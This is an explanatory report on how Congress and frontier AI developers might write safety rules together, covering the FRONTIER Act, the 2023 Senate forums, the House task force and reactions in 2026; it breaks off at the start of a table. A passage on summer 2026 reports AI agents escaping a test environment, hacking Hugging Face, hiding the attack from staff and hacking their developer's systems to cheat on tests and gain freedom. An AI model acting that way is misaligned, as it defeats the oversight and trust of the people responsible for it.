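# Proposals for Congress and frontier AI developers to write safety rules together

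## What would it mean for AI developers and lawmakers to write safety rules together?

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have repeatedly tried to bring the heads of leading AI companies together with lawmakers to work out safety rules for the most powerful AI systems. The incidents of summer 2026 prompted new proposals to do this. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general safety law for the companies that build these systems, but Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, have promised to try to pass one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

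"Convening", the usual word for meetings between AI developers and lawmakers, covers very different activities. An executive may answer a senator's questions, a company lawyer may comment on a draft law, or a company may give lawmakers finished clauses. The company takes part in all three, but they differ in who chooses the law's wording.

### Frontier models and the rules that might govern them

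A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, for example OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. A law needs a more precise definition. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (a California Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Massachusetts Democrat) proposed in July 2026, bases its definition on computing power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps), counting both the original training run and any substantial later modification. Under the bill, any firm that has trained or started training a model above the threshold is a frontier developer.

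The bill then places more duties on larger developers. A "large" developer has had gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The danger in view is what the bill terms catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone to build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. Rules against that risk can take several forms, and the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains most of them:

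- Testing. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses each model for dangerous capabilities and how it decides, on the results, whether to release the model or use it internally.
- An independent audit. Each year an outside auditor checks whether the developer has kept to its framework. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.
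- Incident reporting. A developer has 72 hours to tell the government about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Power to halt a model. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding.

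The audit checks a company against its own framework, so a company with a lax framework can easily pass. For very large developers, the bill therefore adds a second examiner, a licensed "independent verification organization", which judges whether the safeguards themselves are good enough.

Other bills go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model.

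All of these would bind companies whether they agreed or not. By contrast, the accord that six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Statutes, regulations and standards

Binding federal rules come from statutes, which Congress passes, and regulations, which agencies write under those statutes. A regulation can have the same legal force as a statute. Congress gives agencies this power mainly because they have technical expertise and can settle details that a statute leaves open, according to *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. A more precise statute leaves the agency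 less room to make its own policy.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would fix in statute which companies it covers, what they must publish and how large the fines may be. It would leave three matters to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with 180 days for each: the minimum content of a safety framework, the licensing of verification organizations, and the test for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties. Companies would learn much about how strict the regime is only from the regulations.

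Small wording choices in the statute still matter a lot. For example, it lets the Under Secretary "increase" the computing threshold by regulation, but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

A standard is a technical specification, such as how to run a test or what an audit should cover, that a government institute or private standards body publishes. It has legal force only when a statute or regulation requires firms to follow it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must explain how its framework incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", so what companies already do can help determine what the law expects of them.

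The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, give anyone who is interested a chance to comment (typically at least 30 days), review the comments, and respond to them when it issues the final rule. The agency may change the proposal in response but doesn't have to. Companies can comment like anyone else, and they can later ask a court to strike down the rule. Congress has not set a comparable comment period for its own bills.

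States also write AI safety rules. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and sets up incident reporting, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes. A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt broadly, barring states from regulating a whole field, or narrowly, overriding only the state duties that overlap with federal ones.

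The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. By December, none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws. Preemption is still disputed. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* quotes Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, who argues that companies cannot survive under fifty different frameworks. Critics in the same report fear that a federal ban on state rules would leave weak rules or none.

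### How a bill becomes law, and where companies come in

Only a member of the House or Senate may introduce a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that members and their staff usually have nonpartisan attorneys in their chamber's Legislative Counsel office put a proposal into legal language. The proposal can come from anyone, including a company, and suggesting one is the earliest and least visible way for a developer to influence a bill.

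After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to one or more committees that handle its subject. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry. Most bills get no further, because committees receive far more bills than they can consider and the chair decides which ones to take up.

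The committee may then hold a hearing, though a bill can advance without one. Invited witnesses make short statements, submit longer ones in writing and answer questions. They usually include representatives of industries that the bill would affect. Members and staff also gather views through informal briefings.

The committee then holds a markup, a meeting where members debate and vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Company representatives cannot vote or offer amendments, but a member may offer one that a company has suggested. Committees rarely schedule a markup unless they expect the bill to pass, so much of the bargaining happens before the public meeting.

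On the House floor, a majority can usually get its way because its leaders largely control which bills come up and which amendments members may offer. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where most questions have no time limit on debate and ending debate takes three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes. With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes for almost any AI safety bill.

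Both chambers must then agree to identical text. Often one accepts the other's version. If not, they trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group from both chambers that negotiates a compromise, partly in informal talks. Individual clauses can still change at this stage, long after the hearings have ended.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override a veto, and it rarely succeeds. President Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry, so anyone drafting a bill for 2027 has to take his objections into account.

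### Five degrees of company involvement

Companies can take part in this process to five different degrees.

The lightest form of participation is testifying. A committee invites an executive to speak and answer questions, normally in public and on the record. Legislators learn what the company is willing to say in front of cameras and competitors.

Developers are more closely involved when they answer staff's questions in private, such as how they test a model or what a reporting deadline would cost. The answers may be franker than testimony, but outsiders cannot check them and rival experts cannot reply.

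A company can also comment on a draft. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to collect feedback from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed about seven weeks later. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, said in a statement from Obernolte's office that the process had worked, and thanked researchers, experts and civil society advocates. Peters is not a neutral judge of his own bill, and companies may have commented even though he did not thank them. In this process, legislators wrote the draft, others responded, and legislators decided what to change.

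When a company or its trade association supplies text, it reverses that order by proposing the wording of a definition, an exemption or a whole section, which the legislator then accepts, edits or rejects. Only members of Congress can introduce bills, so the finished text carries their names no matter who wrote the first draft.

Developers would be most deeply involved if they had a seat on the body that drafts the rules, with a voice in its decisions and perhaps a vote. No company can have a seat on a congressional committee, because its members are elected legislators. A company could have one on an advisory commission or in negotiated rulemaking, a procedure in which an agency and the affected parties try to agree on the text of a regulation before the agency proposes it.

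Testimony counts as hearing companies, private questions and comments on a draft count as consultation, and supplying text or holding a seat on the drafting body counts as joint drafting. These degrees of involvement depend on who writes the words, which is only a rough guide to influence. A developer that briefs staff every week may shape a bill more than one that holds one of fifteen seats on a commission.

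The standard worry about writing rules together is regulatory capture, in which rules shift away from the public interest and towards the interest of the industry they govern. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, because officials who depend on companies for their facts can gradually come to see a problem as the companies do.

### The forms a convening can take

Standing committees, the permanent panels that each chamber's rules establish by subject, hold most of the power to send bills to the floor. Most other bodies that members might use to involve companies lack that power.

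| Form | Who sits on it | Can it send a bill to the floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal forum | Legislators and the guests they invite, including company heads | No |
| Task force | Usually members whom party leaders choose | No |
| Caucus | Any members who wish to join | No |
| Select committee | Members of one chamber | Only if the chamber gives it that power |
| Joint committee | Members of both chambers | Normally no |
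| Commission | Experts, current or former officials, members of the public, sometimes legislators | No; it advises |

Forums, task forces and caucuses are informal. The AI examples are the Senate forums of 2023 and the House task force that reported in 2024. To register, a House caucus (officially a Congressional Member Organization) needs little more than a name, a statement of purpose and a list of officers, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations*. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations* (2017) notes that many caucuses invite outside groups to speak. A company can therefore easily present its views to one. Any bill that results must still go through a committee.

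Select committees suit subjects that cut across existing committees, as AI does. Their powers depend on how the chamber sets them up. Some are temporary panels that only study a subject, but the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025) describes the House's Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence as working in many ways like a standing committee. Joint committees are usually weaker. The U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions About Committees* explains that they normally cannot report legislation, and today's permanent ones do studies or housekeeping. The joint select committee on the federal deficit in the Congress of 2011–2012 was an exception, with power to consider legislative proposals. So when a senator calls for "a committee on AI", as some did in November 2026, listeners can tell little from the name alone about what the committee could do.

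A commission is the only form in the table that could give a company executive a seat and a vote. Congress has created more than 170 commissions since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026). They can assemble expertise that Congress lacks, work on one problem for months or years, and draft bills. But they may meet in private, and their members are not accountable to voters. Their recommendations are advisory. For five rounds of military base closures, Congress bound itself in advance to special fast-track procedures for considering the commission's list. In most cases, though, it has no duty to respond, and critics complain that it mostly ignores what commissions recommend.

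## What did the Senate forums and the House task force of 2023 and 2024 produce?

Congress's first large attempt to involve AI developers in its work on AI rules was a series of nine informal, closed "AI Insight Forums" held between September and December 2023. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, hosted them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. In May 2024 the four senators published 31 pages of suggestions for Senate committees. A House task force with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans published a much longer report that December.

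Neither effort led to a safety law for frontier developers. Critics of the forums blamed the closed meetings and the prominence of technology executives. The format probably made the senators' proposals vaguer, but bills that went through a more open process in the same years also failed.

### Nine closed sessions

Schumer announced the forums in June 2023, arguing that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). He said he wanted experts to argue with one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", VentureBeat reported. At the first session, only the four hosts could question the guests. Axios (2023) reported beforehand that other senators could attend but not speak.

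The senators hosting the forums did not plan to let participants write the law. Young told VentureBeat that the forums would keep the Senate's committees "in the driver's seat when it comes to the legislative outcomes". Senators heard from companies but presented no draft bill for comment. Some later proposals, by contrast, involve consultation on a text or joint drafting.

The first session, on September 13, 2023, drew almost two dozen guests, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. Each had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion, according to Jalonick and O'Brien's *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (2023). Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, raised the risk of human extinction. Zuckerberg spoke about open-source models and Bill Gates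 about feeding the hungry. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed licensing AI systems, an idea other companies in the room favored.

Schumer asked everyone whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every hand went up. This became the best-known result of the series, but it committed nobody to much, because a guest could support anything from a few disclosure rules to a licensing agency. Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) reported agreement that Congress should act but none on what it should do. According to Confino's *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (2023), the executives' recommendations also "largely tracked with their companies' interests". Zuckerberg, for example, praised open source two months after Meta released its Llama 2 model for free.

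More than sixty senators came to the first session, by Schumer's count. Far fewer came to the later sessions, which were also shorter. At the fourth, sixteen guests had two hours to cover AI in finance, health care, housing and policing. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant who attended, told Miller that she had no time to raise her hand again.

Only the eighth forum, on December 6, dealt mainly with the dangers that today's frontier bills address. Apart from the hosts, Miller lists only two senators who attended any part of it. Schumer began by giving each of the seventeen guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)". These are estimates of how likely it is that AI more capable than people across the board would end in catastrophe or go well. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme AI risk, gave a double-digit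 p(doom), while several others said zero. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, noticed that the zeros came almost entirely from people with money at stake in AI.

Russell's remark is one participant's impression, and he has long argued that the risk is serious. Still, it points to a weakness in the exercise, since senators heard probabilities but had little time to learn the reasoning behind each one. The group then spent an hour each on risks and remedies. Russell thought the remedies deserved longer because nobody had claimed to know how to keep such a system under control.

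### Who was in the room

The published guest lists for the nine forums have 165 entries but name 161 people, because four attended twice. The table groups them by employer. "Industry" includes investors, consultancies, law firms, trade associations and the two retired chief executives, Gates and Schmidt. "Other" covers state officials and their association, former federal officials, retired officers and one musician.

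| Forum and subject | Date (2023) | Industry | Unions | Nonprofits and think tanks | Academics | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening session | Sept. 13 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| 2. Innovation | Oct. 24 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| 3. Workforce | Nov. 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 4. High-impact uses | Nov. 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| 5. Elections | Nov. 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
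| 6. Privacy and liability | Nov. 8 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | Nov. 29 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 8. Extreme risks | Dec. 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| 9. National security | Dec. 6 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 21 |
| All forums | | 73 | 16 | 46 | 22 | 8 | 165 |

A few guests, such as professors who also run companies, could fit in more than one column, but the overall breakdown is fairly stable. Miller counted 44 industry guests among the first 108, the same number as in the table.

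Industry representatives held 44 percent of the places across the whole series but 64 percent in the opening session. That session was also the one that most senators attended and most newspapers covered. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who spoke at the fourth forum, told Miller that she was unhappy with the balance of the first forum and glad that later ones had more diverse voices.

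Frontier developers held few of the 165 seats. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk, who had just founded xAI, held ten, and Microsoft held four more. Most of the industry guests came from banks, defense contractors, media companies, smaller technology firms and investors. The forums covered AI policy broadly, and the safety of the most powerful models was one subject among many.

A headcount also doesn't measure how much each guest spoke or whom the senators found persuasive. Several people who attended the fourth forum told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the speaking time. At the national security forum, Schumer put his first few questions to Schmidt.

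### Why the hosts could close the doors

The Senate's standing rules require committees and subcommittees to meet in public unless members vote to close a meeting for a listed reason, such as protecting national security or trade secrets. The rule did not cover the informal gathering that Schumer and his co-hosts held, so they could keep the press and public out without a vote or a listed reason.

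Two federal transparency laws did not apply to the forums or the task force either, because Congress wrote them to cover the executive branch and not itself. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires groups that advise the president or federal agencies to announce their meetings, hold them in public and release their records. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from a federal agency.

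Outside experts can face much stricter rules when Congress puts them on a commission. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt, to recommend policy to the president and Congress. The commission closed all its plenary and working group meetings to the public in its first year, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that sued it in 2019.

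EPIC won its first ruling in December 2019, when Judge Trevor McFadden held that the commission had to answer requests for its records because the law that created it called it an establishment of the executive branch, as Bloomberg Law's *‘Secret’ Artificial Intelligence Commission Subject to FOIA* (2019) explains. It won again in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), where McFadden held that the commission was subject to the law on advisory committees as well as the records law. In his view, the records law mainly covers documents that already exist, while the committee law requires notice of future meetings and access to them. Lawfare noted that the commission would have to open its meetings and release material without waiting for a request. The commission then held public meetings, and the two sides settled in July 2021, according to EPIC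 (2021).

The result depended on which branch of government Congress had placed the commission in. Schmidt chaired the commission, which had to meet in public, and in 2023 he advised senators on much the same subject at two forums that didn't have to be open to the public.

The forums were only partly secret. Schumer's office published written statements from guests, such as those in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, and many guests described the sessions to reporters. But the public did not get a transcript, so outsiders could not check how a company had answered a challenge to its written statement.

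### Objections to the format, and the replies

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the criticism in the Senate, though they wanted different things. Warren was willing to hear from executives but wanted them at a hearing, where they sometimes testify under oath and senators can press them. She said in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that protected their near-monopolies, they could do it in public. As she left the first forum, she told Raw Story that the people of Massachusetts had not sent her to the Senate "not to ask questions".

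Hawley also disliked the secrecy, but he objected to consulting the companies at all, so an open hearing would have addressed little of his complaint, though most of Warren's. Jalonick and O'Brien reported that he called the event a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and stayed away. He thought executives would use any such invitation to push for rules that suited them, as he said they had done with social media.

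Groups outside Congress raised both points. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that assesses national AI policies, had already written to Schumer in June 2023 about earlier closed briefings for senators. It argued, in a letter quoted by VentureBeat, that any risks senators identified should go on the public record. Sarah Myers West, of the research group AI Now, put the combined wealth of the people at the first forum at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the wider public.

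Other senators defended the meeting, including some who often criticize large companies. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, saw nothing wrong with an exchange of ideas. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said members should hear from everyone and then make up their own minds. Rounds pointed out that the guests competed with one another and held different views. Young challenged Warren and Hawley to name the people they would have added, according to the Washington Examiner.

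The argument for closing the forums to the public was that people speak more freely without an audience. In a floor speech, Schumer praised the first session as "candid, unvarnished, direct" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*). But he did not explain why this frankness required closed doors, either in the speech or in his comments to reporters after the session (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House adviser, stated the argument most clearly. He told VentureBeat that people can be more direct when they don't have to stick to public talking points, but that nobody is then accountable for what they say.

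From the available accounts, holding the first forum in private seems to have achieved little. Musk warned of extinction and Zuckerberg promoted open source inside the room, and both told reporters the same things outside it. Participants may have made franker remarks that never leaked, so it is hard to test the argument that privacy encouraged candor.

Warren's alternative also has a practical problem, because invited witnesses can decline. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was on the guest list for the first forum. In June 2026 he declined to testify at a public hearing on AI. Warren criticized him in a Senate Banking Committee statement for having a private dinner with Republican senators instead. A committee can subpoena a witness who refuses, but that takes a majority or a willing chair.

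### The roadmap and its $32 billion

The four hosts published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), generally known as the roadmap. They addressed it to the Senate's committees. SiliconANGLE's *Bipartisan Senate group proposes $32B in annual federal funding for AI innovation* (2024) quotes their explanation that they had set out to complement the committees' work because AI does not fall neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction.

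The hosts recommended more research money, worker training, a federal privacy law, transparency requirements for AI, protection against discriminatory uses, and steps to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, according to Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in their recommendations and noted that the hosts mostly asked committees to look at how existing rules apply to AI.

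In their roadmap, the Senate forums' hosts called for spending on AI innovation outside defense to reach "at least $32 billion per year", which comes to at least $160 billion over five years. Press accounts reported the figure in two ways. The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* mentioned at least $32 billion but gave no period, so a reader could take it for a single sum.

The hosts took the $32 billion figure from the final report that Schmidt's commission published in 2021, and guests at the closed forums repeated it in 2023. Schumer recalled one person at the opening session asking for $32 billion, and participants in the innovation forum told him that "at a minimum $32 billion" was needed for programs such as a national research computing resource, as Axios (2023) reported. The figure was only a target, because the hosts left it to the Appropriations Committee and the executive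 branch to work out how to fund it.

Schumer called the roadmap "balanced" between supporting innovation and reducing risk. Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and a guest at the first forum, told Roll Call (2024) that it was "scant on details", especially on guardrails. Tech Policy Press found that civil society groups were almost uniformly negative. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now wrote that a long list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law, and that the research money could further concentrate the industry. They wanted companies to have to demonstrate that products are safe before release.

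Public Knowledge, a consumer group whose president had spoken at the privacy forum, was milder. It credited the forums with educating policymakers but worried that the resulting legislation would neglect the kinds of values that public interest groups had raised. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, gave some support to the first point when she said after the opening session that she had expected "a nothingburger" and had learned a lot.

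### The critics' shadow report

Five days after the roadmap came out, EPIC and 52 other organizations and advocates published a rival "shadow report" titled *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (EPIC, 2024). The signatories included AI Now, Accountable Tech and Friends of the Earth. They argued that legislation should have started from years of research on harm from AI systems, much of it older than ChatGPT. They thought Schumer had instead started from what the industry wanted to discuss, then committed taxpayers' money to innovation without explaining how the public would benefit.

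Their main criticism was of the process. They wrote that any legislative effort that begins with industry in charge is "fated not only to fail the public interest" but to make AI's existing harms worse (quoted in Axios, 2024). They wanted future efforts to start by consulting civil society and to give "meaningful power" to people who represent affected communities. This would give those communities a part in decisions, which a more balanced guest list would not have done, since the forums gave no guest that role.

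The roadmap partly fits their account. The hosts specified an amount for research funding and asked for it quickly, but they only invited committees to consider most safeguards. The roadmap also reflected requests from guests other than companies, however. Consumer and civil liberties groups had pressed for a national privacy law at the sixth forum, and the hosts endorsed one. The hosts also supported protection against discriminatory AI, an issue civil rights groups had raised repeatedly.

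The wider claim that a process led by industry must fail the public needs evidence from many such processes. The guest lists also make it less clear that industry led the forums. Executives dominated the opening session, but elected senators chose the subjects, ran the discussions and wrote the roadmap.

### The House task force

The House chose a more conventional format. In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, created a task force of 24 members, half from each party, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Jay Obernolte, who later proposed the FRONTIER Act, chaired the task force, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The members had to agree on the final report, so either party could block a recommendation it disliked.

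The House task force met more than 100 experts over several months, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). A group of 24 legislators that gathers evidence together for most of a year has more chance to check witnesses' claims against each other than a senator who listens to a single session. Unlike Schumer's guests, who only had to state their views, the members also had to settle their differences well enough to sign a common text.

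The task force published its report on December 17, 2024. The report has 253 pages, 15 chapters, 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to the passage that Iyer and Hendrix quote in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024), though the law firm Steptoe counted 85 recommendations. The report's principles include promoting innovation, protecting against harm, and asking whether a problem with AI is new or whether existing law already covers it. Lieu described the report as a foundation for both American leadership and "appropriate guardrails".

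As the title of DLA Piper's summary indicates, the members favored a sectoral approach, in which the agencies that already oversee fields such as banking or medicine regulate AI within them. This approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software but fits frontier models less well, because the same model can serve a bank, a hospital and a hacker, and no existing agency is responsible for judging whether it is safe to release. Obernolte's 2026 bill would create a position in the Commerce Department for that purpose, which suggests that he came to see the gap.

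Few of the recommendations correspond to a later statute. The closest case is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them on request. The task force had discussed harm from synthetic images, but senators introduced the bill in June 2024, six months before the task force reported, so the report can hardly have been its source. The act does not regulate how developers test, secure or release their models.

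### Did the format doom the legislation?

Schumer said in September 2023, and again in late November, that AI legislation was months away. The forums failed by that standard, but before blaming their format, one would want to see evidence that bills developed through a more open process in the same period did better.

Days before the first forum, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a framework that would require companies to get a license for high-risk AI systems and answer to an independent oversight body. Blumenthal told the Washington Examiner that testimony at his subcommittee's public hearings had helped shape it. Warren recommended public hearings as the route to legislation, but this process was not wholly open, since Blumenthal had also met privately with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, before one of the hearings. The framework never became law.

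Bills against deceptive AI in election campaigns had even better prospects. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed a ban on materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. Hawley and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, were among the sponsors. Microsoft endorsed the ban, and Schumer named elections as one of his highest priorities. The November 2024 election also set a deadline, but Congress did not enact the ban or Klobuchar's separate bill to require labels on political ads made with AI before then.

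Congress had failed in the same way before the forums. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill through the ordinary process, by a large majority from both parties, but the bill went no further. Jalonick and O'Brien noted in 2023 that lawmakers also pointed to their failure to pass social media legislation. These are only a few bills, and each had its own opponents, but they show that public hearings and bipartisan sponsors were not enough to get a technology law through Congress in those years.

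Party division explains more, because Democrats held a narrow Senate majority in 2023 and 2024 while Republicans held the House, so any law needed support from both. Jalonick and O'Brien found that some members feared too much regulation and others too little, often along party lines. Young said he had joined the effort partly to prevent an overly broad law. Shortly before the seventh forum, he reported less disagreement than he had expected and said labor was the most likely exception. But it is easier for members to agree when nobody is negotiating the wording of a bill. A member who accepts "transparency" in general may still vote against a specific requirement to disclose training data.

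Timing was also a problem, partly because of the format. The nine forums took almost three months, and the hosts took another five to write the roadmap, which left less than six months before the election. The week the roadmap appeared, Mintz judged that a comprehensive AI law was unlikely in that Congress. A quicker process might have given committees another half-year, although the fate of the election bills is a reason to doubt they would have used it.

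When the Senate majority changed in January 2025, Schumer lost control of the chamber's agenda and the roadmap lost its main source of support. The change came too late to explain why nothing passed in 2024, and it explains even less about the House, where Republicans kept their majority and Johnson remained speaker. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted that the task force reported just as Republicans were about to take full control of Congress and the White House. Obernolte's party then had two years to act on the report he had led, and it enacted no general safety law.

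The format more clearly affected what the hosts produced. When guests at the first forum disagreed over licensing, no one had a clause to amend or a compromise to offer IBM and its opponents. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology and spoke at the innovation forum, told Miller that the important part would be when senators started "putting pen to paper". After the last session, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in, and five months later the hosts sent them a list of topics.

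Bargaining over the wording of legislation took place outside the forums. Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, a guest at the seventh forum, told Miller that his organization was working with the staff of four senators on the free speech protections in the NO FAKES Act, a draft bill on digital copies of performers. Despite its differences from the forums, the House task force also produced recommendations but no bill. In both chambers, the lack of a draft bill probably did more than the closed meetings to leave the hardest disagreements unresolved.

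## What did members of Congress propose after the AI incidents of summer 2026?

In September 2026, members of Congress proposed holding a special session on AI, cancelling a recess, having experts brief them privately, and meeting with the heads of leading AI companies. Only the meeting centered on the developers. House Speaker Mike Johnson proposed it as a substitute for emergency legislation, and sixteen days later he joined company leaders at a White House lunch that ended in a voluntary accord. None of the members who made these proposals publicly suggested drafting a law with developers, although Johnson's wording did not rule it out.

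### From the Hugging Face breach to the calls for a slowdown

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their test environment, gone online and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The models were working as agents, meaning they carried out tasks without constant human supervision. OpenAI and a group of independent researchers later published separate reports on the attack. They found that 700 agents had coordinated it and tried to hide it from OpenAI's employees, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. The agents also hacked some of OpenAI's own systems to cheat on tests or gain more freedom.

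Congress did little at first. On September 4, Irwin (2026) wrote in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that politicians were focused on other things, with the Senate in recess until September 14. The same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

The mood changed after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his posts drew more than 100 million views within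 days. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. By the end of that week, two safety researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google, had also announced they were leaving.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Several of the executives who had raised their hands in support of an unspecified government role at the first Senate forum in 2023 were now asking for limits on their companies' main product.

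Some in Washington distrusted the warnings. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon was working with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Some Democrats had doubts too. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a senior Democrat on a committee said "I think he's wrong" and added that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

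Within five days of the resignation, members had put forward four different responses that involved bringing people together.

| Proposal | Date (2026) | Who would take part | Intended result | Part for developers |
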